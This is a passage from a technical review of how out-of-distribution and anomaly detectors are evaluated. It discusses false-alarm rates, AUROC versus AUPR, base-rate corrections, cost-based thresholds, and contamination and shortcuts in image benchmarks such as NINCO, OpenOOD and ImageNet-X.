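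*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) audited anomaly detection in surveillance video with four public datasets and four pretrained image networks. The detector stored the features of normal frames from one dataset, then scored each test frame by its average distance from the five most similar stored frames. Rashidi tested every network on every pairing of training and test datasets, which gave 64 evaluations, 48 of them with different datasets for training and testing. For each evaluation, Rashidi set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the anomalous frames and assumed a camera that records ten frames a second.

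The median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. It was 26,406 when the training and test frames came from the same dataset and 32,456 when they didn't. The rarity of anomalies explains little of this. The detector was very weak, with an average AUROC of 70.4 percent on the same dataset and 49.9 percent on a different one. An hour of video has 36,000 frames, so the overall median means that the detector flagged about 89 percent of normal frames. Flagging 90 percent of frames at random would have caught as many anomalies. Counting frames also inflates the total, since a mistake that lasts ten seconds counts as 100 false alarms. But even an FPR of 5 percent would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

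None of these systems detects only novelty. Rashidi's labels mark anomalies such as a bicycle on a footpath, and Naagarajan and Streif's mark failed tasks, though an agent can fail at a familiar task or succeed at an unfamiliar one. The base rate affects a novelty detector's precision in the same way, but the detector's TPR and FPR have to come from tests that include novel inputs.

### The precision-recall curve

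A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall, another name for the TPR, on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is called AUPR or AUPRC. The usual way to compute this area from a finite sample is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each outlier's score.

In the ROC example, the ten inputs from highest score to lowest were two outliers, one in-distribution input, two outliers, one in-distribution input, one outlier and three in-distribution inputs. Precision at the five outliers is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, so the average precision is 85 percent. A detector that scores at random has an AUPR of about the base rate, which here is 50 percent.

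Because AUPR depends on the base rate, a figure from a balanced test says little about a deployment in which outliers are rare. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a simple correction. If the test set has base rate π and the deployment has base rate π₀, multiply the number of false alarms by

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

and recompute precision as TP / (TP + w × FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of real and false alarms. This gives the same answer as putting π₀ into the precision formula. For the ten scores and a deployment base rate of 1 percent, w is 99. The five precisions become 100, 100, 2.9, 3.9 and 2.5 percent, and average precision falls from 85 to 42 percent, while AUROC stays at 84.

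Siblini and colleagues tested their correction on credit-card transactions, 0.17 percent of which were fraudulent, against an older method that randomly discards test examples until the set has the desired mix. The correction nearly matched the average of 1,000 such samples without sampling. They also advise choosing π₀ close to the real base rate. On four datasets with base rates below 1 percent, AUPR recalculated for a base rate of 50 percent ranked models more like AUROC than like the original AUPR.

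The correction can't make up for too few in-distribution inputs. In the ten-score example, 40 of the 42 points come from the two outliers that scored above all five in-distribution inputs. Five inputs are too few to distinguish an FPR of 0 from one of 10 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, precision would be 100 percent with the first FPR and 4 percent with the second.

The same difficulty affects full-sized benchmarks. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a detector with a TPR of 95 percent can wrongly flag only nine or ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images if half of its alarms are to be real. The standard error of that count is about three images, which is enough to move the estimated precision from 50 percent to 43 or 60 percent. *Resolving power* (2023) likewise warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise estimates when samples are small and classes are very unequal in size.

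### Whether rare outliers call for AUPR

Many researchers recommend AUPR over AUROC whenever one class is much rarer than the other. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), on finding anomalies in industrial data, gives the usual reason, that precision ignores the large number of correctly accepted negatives. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the recommendation as a general rule. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

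Their main objection comes from writing the two areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen outlier, and let A(t) be the share of all inputs that score above t. Then

- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)
- AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / A(t)

At a high threshold, few inputs score above t, so A(t) is small and a given FPR lowers AUPR more. AUROC has no such weighting, so swapping an in-distribution input with an outlier ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. The same swap raises AUPR more when the pair is near the top.

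Two such swaps are possible among the ten scores. Swapping the inputs at 7.7 and 6.9 raises AUROC from 84 to 88 percent and average precision from 85 to 90 percent. Swapping those at 5.2 and 4.6 also raises AUROC to 88 percent, but it raises average precision only to 88 percent.

Which swap is more useful depends on the threshold the system will use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPR where false alarms are the worse mistake, as when chemists choose a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests. In cancer screening, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so thresholds are low and the swaps that matter are among low scores. They recommend AUROC for this case, even though cancer is rare. They also prefer AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how the models will be used.

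Another objection to AUPR is that it can be unfair to groups with lower base rates. It tends to reward improvements in the group with more positives, because that group supplies more of the high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 percent, and choosing changes by AUPR favoured the first group. In one version, it also lowered AUROC in the second. In their tests on real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, and the effect was clearer when the rates differed more. A novelty detector could have the same problem if, for example, one hospital sends it far more unfamiliar scans than another.

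The objection is persuasive as advice on choosing between models, but it doesn't make AUROC a good predictor of how useful the alarms will be. McDermott and colleagues treat that as a separate question of communication, and they don't object to reporting both areas or the full curves. Equal weighting also isn't neutral for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, because much of AUROC's weight goes to thresholds that operator would never use. As *Resolving power* explains, choosing AUROC or AUPR can change how two detectors rank only if their curves cross. For an operator with a rough idea of the base rate, precision and TPR at a threshold the system could really use are more informative than either area.

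### When low precision is acceptable

Although its precision is only 1.9 percent, an alarm from that detector makes an outlier 19 times as likely as before. Whether the alarm is worth acting on depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let c_miss be the loss from a miss and c_false the loss from a false alarm, with no loss for correct decisions. For an input x, let L(x) = p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the likelihood ratio that gives the best possible ROC curve. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are L(x) × π/(1 − π).

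Staying silent has an expected cost of c_miss times the probability that x is an outlier. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of c_false times the probability that it is in-distribution. The alarm is cheaper when the odds of an outlier exceed c_false/c_miss, so the rule with the lowest expected cost is to flag x when

L(x) > (1 − π) × c_false / (π × c_miss).

The base rate and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm determine how far down the ranking of inputs the alarms should go, but they don't change the ranking itself. If the base rate is 0.1 percent and the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 999, so x should raise an alarm only if it is at least 999 times as likely under the outlier source as under the in-distribution one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.999, which is almost the same as the threshold of 1 for equally bad errors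 and equal numbers of outliers and ordinary inputs.

The next table gives the total cost per million inputs at that base rate for the detector with a 95 percent TPR and a 5 percent FPR. A false alarm costs one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Never raise an alarm | Use the detector | Always raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 999,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99,950 | 999,000 |

Precision is 1.9 percent in both rows. When a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, using the detector results in 50 times as much total harm as having no detector. In the row where a miss is more harmful, the detector reduces total harm by 90 percent. It breaks even when a miss is about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. A general requirement that half of all alarms be real would rule out a detector like this even where it prevents a great deal of harm.

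This calculation assumes that every false alarm causes only a small loss and that every real alarm prevents the harm. Both assumptions are plausible for a robot that slows down for a second or a classifier that passes an image to a larger model. They are less plausible when every alarm goes to a person, who may start to ignore them. An outlier that the detector catches but the person ignores then does as much harm as one the detector misses.

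The rule also requires the likelihood ratio, which an operator rarely has. With an ordinary novelty score, the operator would instead look for the threshold that minimises π × c_miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_false × FPR. The operator can estimate the FPR at each threshold from in-distribution data, but the TPR depends on outliers that may not have arrived yet.

### Unknown base rates and bursts of outliers

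Operators often don't know the base rate either, and it may change. Siblini and colleagues point out that in some applications it can change tenfold from one day to the next. For the detector in the tables, a drop in the base rate from 1 to 0.1 percent would reduce precision from 16 to 1.9 percent.

Counting alarms is a poor way to estimate how common outliers are. This detector flags 5.09 percent of all inputs when the base rate is 0.1 percent, and 5.9 percent when it is 1 percent. The difference of 0.8 points is about as large as the standard deviation of the FPR after calibration on 999 in-distribution inputs, which is 0.7 points. An operator who saw 5.9 percent couldn't tell whether outliers had become ten times more common or the threshold had been slightly too low from the start.

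Checking a random sample of alarms is better because it estimates precision directly, without a base rate. But it gives no information about misses, which are hard to find. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, only about 1 in 19,000 inputs that raise no alarm is an outlier, so a reviewer would have to check roughly that many to find one.

The formula also treats each input separately, while real outliers often come in bursts. If a camera lens cracks, every image may be an outlier until someone replaces the lens. A base rate of 0.1 percent could mean one odd image in every thousand, or a camera that works for 999 hours and is broken for one. Precision per image is 1.9 percent in both cases, but in the second the alarms cluster, which an operator can use.

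Suppose the system alerts someone only when at least 10 of 20 consecutive images exceed the threshold. If false alarms are independent and each ordinary image has a 5 percent chance of causing one, about one in 90 million blocks of 20 ordinary images triggers an alert. At a TPR of 95 percent, a block from the broken camera almost always triggers one. Nearly all alerts would then be real, even though the detector and the base rate have not changed.

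This remedy will almost never raise an alert for a lone outlier, so it suits broken equipment better than rare objects. False alarms also tend to cluster, because consecutive video frames look alike and probably get similar scores. If all 20 images in a block were nearly identical, the chance of a false alert would stay close to 5 percent. The operator therefore has to measure false alerts on real sequences of ordinary inputs rather than calculate them from the FPR for single images.

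### The limited attention of whoever answers

Erbacher calculated how many analysts a large network would need to examine every alarm. Incoming traffic of 2.5 trillion bytes a day comes to about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37 percent of those packets raise false alarms, a rate he considered typical or even optimistic, there are about 442,000 false alarms an hour. One analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need roughly 37,000 analysts.

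That total treats every packet as a separate investigation, and Erbacher notes that counting whole sessions instead would make the problem smaller. He cites a survey of security executives in which 52 percent of alerts were false and 64 percent were redundant, which suggests that merging duplicates could save much of the work. He also objects that nobody tests the claim that analysts can dismiss many or even most false alarms at a glance. Such a test would matter a great deal for the cost rule, because dismissing a false alarm might take two seconds rather than the five minutes implied by 12 alerts an hour.

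Staff can also choose when to respond. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring all of them makes the detector worthless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle, and using the scores to decide which runs people review first. A team that can check 50 runs a day checks the 50 with the highest scores, without having to estimate the base rate. But 50 may not be enough. If 100,000 inputs arrive every hour and 0.1 percent are outliers, an analyst who examines 12 an hour will leave at least 88 of the 100 outliers unexamined, even with a perfect detector. In a burst, the 12 highest scores may all come from the same broken camera, while a more serious outlier ranks below them.

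## Whether pairs of image datasets test novelty

The precision formula needs a true-positive rate, which researchers usually measure by using a second image dataset as the outliers. The test assumes that a detector can tell the two datasets apart only by recognising that the second is unfamiliar. But the datasets may differ in how people collected, cropped or compressed the images, and a detector that detects those differences can score well without recognising anything new.

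### Separating datasets by their pixels

Some popular outlier sets made detection especially easy. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on photographs from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that they had shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues later left these resized versions out of OpenOOD because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) tested whether a detector could work without being able to recognise objects such as cats or bridges. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to CIFAR-10's pixel values, one colour channel at a time, and scored each image by how unlikely its pixels were.

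| Outliers for CIFAR-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| iSUN (another set of scenes) | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out of training | 11.2% |

Average precision depends on the base rate, so the last row should be compared with its own chance level, which is about 10 percent because a held-out class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The model was therefore barely better than chance at detecting a new kind of object in familiar-looking pictures, although it separated most of the other datasets almost perfectly.

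Avoiding resizing doesn't solve the problem, since the model also did well on cropped Tiny ImageNet. Among the separate datasets, it failed only on cropped LSUN, where most of the pictures are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. These look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less around a similar average, so the model assigns them a high likelihood. Ahmed and Courville got about 87.5 percent on this dataset just by measuring how much edge detail each picture contained.

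They make the same objection to digits, scenes and random noise, which all differ in simple image statistics from photographs of objects. Their experiment proves that shortcuts are available, but not that every detector uses them. Maximum softmax probability, for instance, relies on whatever the network learned in order to classify objects. The evidence is stronger for detectors fitted on sample outliers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* traced most of their reported gain to recognising the dataset.

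A detector that relies on such shortcuts could flag an image because the camera's compression setting changed, yet miss a new animal. Ahmed and Courville want an object recogniser to do the opposite, although researchers disagree about how to label altered images of known classes. Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time from a single dataset, so that familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same source.

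A much harder test uses five groups of closely related ImageNet classes, again measuring average precision. Maximum softmax probability averaged 23.9 percent for 12 breeds of hound, compared with about 8 percent for random scores. For six kinds of spider, it averaged 21.2 percent, compared with about 17 percent for random scores.

Some shortcuts remain even within one dataset. Ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in someone's hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise holding out each class in turn and averaging the results, which makes it less likely that one such quirk determines which detector scores best.

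### Outliers that show known classes

An outlier dataset can also contain objects from the classifier's training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier datasets commonly paired with ImageNet. They counted an image as in-distribution if any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared anywhere in it, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

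| Outlier dataset | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is visible in the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlap depends on what a particular photograph shows. One labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, and one labelled "striped" may show a zebra.

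Contamination can penalise the better network. One supposed outlier shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, the stronger of the two networks compared, gave the pole a high probability, so the detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. The older ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, and its rejection of the image counted as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues make in-distribution images the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of supposed outliers that the detector accepts. Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector, both on a vision transformer. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore inflated both error rates and narrowed the gap between the detectors. Even a detector that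 rejected every real outlier would have an FPR95 of about 54 percent on Species if it accepted 95 percent of the images with known objects.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a replacement dataset with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its creators checked each class's definition and biological classification for overlap with ImageNet, then inspected every image themselves. To help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they displayed a network's five most likely answers beside each image. They discarded images that contained an object from those classes, or where they could not tell.

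Results for separate classes show errors that an average would hide. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best combination overall, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, accepted 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84 percent of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, and they point out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts a system might encounter. An error rate on NINCO therefore does not estimate the error rate in use.

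Their definition of an outlier is also strict. A photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, counts as in-distribution if there are oranges in the background, because ImageNet has a class for oranges. Someone using the classifier to identify animals would probably want that photograph flagged as an outlier. A rule that considered only the main object would remove some of the contamination, but the hayfield images would still count as in-distribution because their main subject is hay.

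Careful checking doesn't remove every labeling error. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had marked as showing none of the ImageNet classes. They found an object from one of those classes in 197 images and could not decide about another 72.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in tests for networks that locate and label several objects in a scene. Up to 13 percent of the objects in the outlier test sets belonged to classes the network knew, and the in-distribution sets contained objects from classes it didn't know. They conclude that these mistakes severely distorted published results and contributed to the high false-positive rates.

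### What a pretrained network has already seen

Pictures of house numbers are new to a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. Novelty is harder to establish for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the web, or for a chatbot that accepts pictures, because their training data cover an enormous range of subjects and companies often don't publish them. A researcher can still leave "Great Pyrenees" off the list of classes given to CLIP, but CLIP's training data probably include pictures of that breed of dog. The test then measures whether the detector can identify an image that matches none of the listed names.

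An outlier class can be hard to detect even if it appeared in the pretraining data. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that occur in the larger ImageNet-21K with those that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped detection. A network trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92 percent of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, yet their best detector, which used a network pretrained on the same data, classified almost all of these images as in-distribution.

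For models that answer questions about images, *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks for objects that training probably covered poorly, either because they are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. It argues that a category missing from the training data is the wrong definition of novelty for these models.

To find such cases, they took ordinary photographs and driving scenes from four public datasets and paired each image with object categories. Two networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each category matched the image. A network flagged a pair if the category's score was low or if a different category scored higher. Pairs that both networks flagged became the hard set, and pairs that only one flagged became the simple set. People checked samples of the results.

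The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether a category is present. It asks about each pair in two opposite wordings, so a model can't gain by always answering yes. Most of the ten models tested were 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary pairs. Several models found about 90 percent of the objects present in ordinary pairs, but that share was 26 to 43 points lower in the hard set.

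This measures a real weakness, since a driving system that misses a half-hidden pedestrian is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about novelty. Lin and colleagues selected pairs that were difficult for two networks and then showed that they were difficult for other networks too. They also report very little overlap between such pairs and the training data of open models, but for closed models they rely on the drop in accuracy, which doesn't distinguish unfamiliar pictures from hard ones. The main test also requires an answer about a named object and has no novelty score or alarm, so a model could do badly on it even if its confidence was appropriately low.

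### The OpenOOD benchmark

Inconsistent tests add to these problems. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD v1.5 standardizes the datasets, their splits, and the software for about 40 methods.

| In-distribution data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
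| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The benchmark divides the CIFAR-10 test images into 9,000 for scoring and 1,000 for choosing settings, and the ImageNet validation images into 45,000 and 5,000. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They trained each network three times and averaged the results, except on the full ImageNet.

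The near group includes a safeguard against shortcuts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so they differ very little in how their images were collected and processed. SSB-hard likewise takes its classes from ImageNet-21K.

"Near" means different things in the two halves of the table. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near outliers for ImageNet are therefore harder by construction, so their difficulty isn't independent evidence that similarity to the training data causes errors. SSB-hard's contamination could also account for some of that difficulty.

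### Rankings that change with the pair

Under this common protocol, the best detector still depends on the data. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
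| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On near outliers, nearest neighbours beat maximum softmax probability by 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 4.9 points for ImageNet. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the CIFAR-10 scores varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs. Network depth may have contributed, since the CIFAR-10 tests used an 18-layer network and the ImageNet tests a 50-layer one. Depth alone can't explain the reversal, though, because nearest neighbours also lost on ImageNet-200 with an 18-layer network. ASH changed even more, from the worst of these four detectors for CIFAR-10 to the best for ImageNet.

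*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses two small artificial examples to show why neither confidence nor distance can always be the better way to detect outliers. Each example has two familiar classes of points on a plane, and both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule classify the familiar test points perfectly. In one example, the outliers lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. The linear classifier is more confident about the outliers than about familiar points, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0 percent, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100 percent.

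In the other example, the outliers lie close to the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low, and maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 100 percent. The familiar points are widely scattered, and a few lie right beside the outliers. Distance to the nearest training point therefore makes the outliers look familiar, and its AUROC is 32.5 percent.

Real datasets gave less extreme but still inconsistent results. Tajwar and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and formed 16 dataset pairs. With settings chosen without outliers, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With only a tenth of the training data, it won on three. They attribute the drop to the detector's need to estimate how features vary together, which takes a lot of data.

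How a network is trained also matters. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same basic architecture and training images but different training methods. The tests used eight outlier datasets in four categories: near, far, "extreme" (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic.

The outlier category explained 34 percent of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of training method and detector explained another 21 percent, far more than either alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, on which nearly every method did poorly, the combination's share rose to 33 percent. The best detector overall, SCALE, had an average rank of only 5.15 out of 21.

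Several detectors did best, or almost best, on the standard version of ResNet-50, which suggests that their designers had adapted them to it. AUROC tended to rise with classifier accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2 percent, then declined slightly among more accurate networks. A published ranking based on one network therefore may not hold for another network trained on the same images.

### Where the scores stand

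By 2025, the easier ImageNet pairs no longer separated the leading methods well. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors based on CLIP. Their AUROCs ranged from 90.4 to 94.8 percent on the far outliers, and from 60.4 to 82.5 percent on SSB-hard and NINCO pooled.

Noda and colleagues call the easier benchmarks saturated and propose harder ones. To build ImageNet-X, they sort ImageNet's classes into 558 groups of closely related classes and split each group, so that dalmatians, for example, are in-distribution and Great Pyrenees are outliers. The in-distribution and outlier sets each have 500 classes and 25,000 images. They also split two other datasets, one of wildlife photographs from camera traps and one of satellite images of buildings and land use. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of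 the nine detectors, all of which compare images with words.

| Detector | Far outliers | Near outliers | ImageNet-X | Camera traps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

NegLabel was the best of all nine on far outliers but the second worst on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt was the best on ImageNet-X but the worst on the camera-trap photographs, so someone using the ImageNet-X results to choose a detector for a nature reserve would have picked the wrong one. The low scores on the last two datasets partly reflect how poorly CLIP recognises the familiar classes. Without extra training examples, it correctly classified 7.6 percent of the ordinary camera-trap images and 20.1 percent of the satellite images,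 and a network that can't recognise known classes has little basis for detecting new ones.

The OpenOOD groups were still in use in 2026. On near outliers for ImageNet, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also compares images with words, had an AUROC of 80.2 percent on SSB-hard and 84.2 percent on NINCO. The average, 82.2 percent, matches the best result of Zhang and colleagues, who combined ASH with a network trained on randomly altered images. The networks differ too much for this match to show a lack of progress in the field, but near outliers were clearly still a problem for this kind of method.

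Contamination makes the SSB-hard score difficult to interpret. If a detector ranked every real outlier in SSB-hard above every ImageNet image, but treated the 41.6 percent of pictures with known classes like ImageNet images, its AUROC would be only about 79 percent, because it would order the pairs involving those pictures at random. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* scored slightly higher, although its AUROC on NINCO was only 84 percent. If its AUROC on the real outliers in SSB-hard was also 84 percent, it must have ranked the pictures with known classes as more novel than ordinary ImageNet images about 75 percent of the time. This raises the score, even though Bitterwolf and colleagues would count many of the resulting alarms as mistakes.

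Larger classifiers did much better on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, and the best wrongly accepted only about 17 percent of NINCO images while accepting 95 percent of ImageNet's. On their own set of mislabelled ImageNet images, the best detector wrongly accepted 65 percent. These figures somewhat understate the errors to expect, because each comes from whichever detector turned out to do best on that dataset.

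The mislabelled images went through the same collection process as the in-distribution ones, so detectors can't identify them by differences between sources. They are also unusually hard, since people had already mislabelled each one. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. In 55 percent of the images, the subject is a close relative of the class in the original label. Every combination of network and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried wrongly accepted at least 51 percent of these images. This is strong evidence that detectors still miss subtle novelty, but it doesn't show how often a deployed system would encounter it.

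### The case for dataset pairs

Testing on dataset pairs takes few resources, and other researchers can repeat the tests exactly. The baseline results in *Mining the Shadows* (2026) include the same averages that Zhang and colleagues published for ImageNet-200, so researchers can compare a new method with old ones under the same rules. A test at a hospital or on a road may be more realistic, but outsiders often can't repeat it, and several conditions may change at once.

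Easy outliers can also expose basic failures that harder ones miss. Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey ones, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. They suggest counting a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10 percent of the images. With one modern network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while maximum softmax probability rejected them all. A variant, relative Mahalanobis, was among the most consistent detectors on NINCO, but it failed at least two of the 17 sets on at least 21 of 26 networks.

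Among the methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet, those with higher scores on far outliers also generally had higher scores on near ones, although the near scores improved more slowly. ASH, for example, beat maximum softmax probability by 10.5 points on far outliers and 2.2 on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near scores may have lagged partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets.

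The trend has exceptions. Nearest neighbours gained 5.0 points on far outliers but lost 4.9 on near ones. ViM, which combines a network's features with its logits, gained 7.5 points on far outliers but lost 3.9 on near ones. A researcher who tested either method only on far outliers would have reported an improvement over maximum softmax probability and missed that the method was worse at detecting the outliers that most resemble the training data.

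## Whether an alarm is scored against novelty or against error

All of these benchmarks score an alarm by the image's source dataset or class, regardless of whether the classifier labels the image correctly. If a detector flags a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong, the benchmark counts a false alarm. Whether that is fair depends on the alarm's purpose, which could be to detect unfamiliar images or to catch classifier errors.

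### Four inputs and three labels

Suppose a classifier has learned from clear photographs and can answer only "dog" or "cat". It gets a clear dog right, gets one blurred dog right, calls another blurred dog a cat, and calls a horse a dog. A detector raises an alarm on all four. Which alarms are correct depends on how the test defines the thing to be detected:

| Input | From another distribution | Of an unknown class | The model errs |
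|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, classified correctly | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| Blurred dog, classified correctly | correct | false alarm | false alarm |
| Blurred dog, classified wrongly | correct | false alarm | correct |
| Horse | correct | correct | correct |

The definitions give the same result for the clear dog and the horse but not for the blurred dogs. They would also differ on a clear dog misclassified as a cat, where an alarm is correct only under the last definition.

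The next table uses invented numbers for 100 images and two detectors. Detector A reacts strongly to blur, and detector B reacts only to horses. To keep the arithmetic short, each detector gives all images of the same kind the same novelty score.

| Kind of image | Number | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog or cat, classified correctly | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blurred, classified correctly | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
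| Blurred, classified wrongly | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Horse | 20 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the target is images from another distribution, A scores all 50 of them above all 50 clear images, so its AUROC is 100 percent. If the target is an unknown class, the horses outscore only the 50 clear images among the 80 images of dogs and cats, so the AUROC is 62.5 percent. If the target is errors, the 30 errors and 70 correct answers form 2,100 pairs. The blurred errors outscore the correct answers in all 700 of their pairs, and the horses do so in 1,000 of their 1,400, so the AUROC is 81 percent.

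| AUROC | From another distribution | Of an unknown class | The model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| Detector B | 70% | 100% | 83.3% |

Precision changes even more. At a threshold of 0.5, A flags the 30 blurred images. All 30 alarms are correct under the first definition, none under the second, and 10 under the third.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on whether they are scored on detecting unknown classes or errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They took the images from the larger ImageNet-21K so that the two sets would differ little in how people gathered them. They then compared maximum softmax probability with a detector that uses the largest logit. Averaged over 13 networks, the largest logit had a slightly higher AUROC for unknown classes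 (80.5 percent against 79.8) but a lower one for errors (84.1 against 86.9).

The two detectors ranked the unknown-class images almost identically. The main difference was that the largest logit gave lower novelty scores to ImageNet images that the classifier got wrong. Those images belong to known classes, so lowering their scores improves results on a test of unknown classes, but someone trying to catch errors would want those scores to be higher.

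### Full-spectrum testing

Full-spectrum testing uses the unknown-class label and adds altered images of known classes to the in-distribution side. If dogs are a known class, an alarm on a blurred photograph of a dog counts as false. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al.) keeps the same outlier datasets and adds three sets of known-class images: 10,000 with corruptions such as blur and noise, a set showing the objects in other styles, and a set of newly collected photographs.

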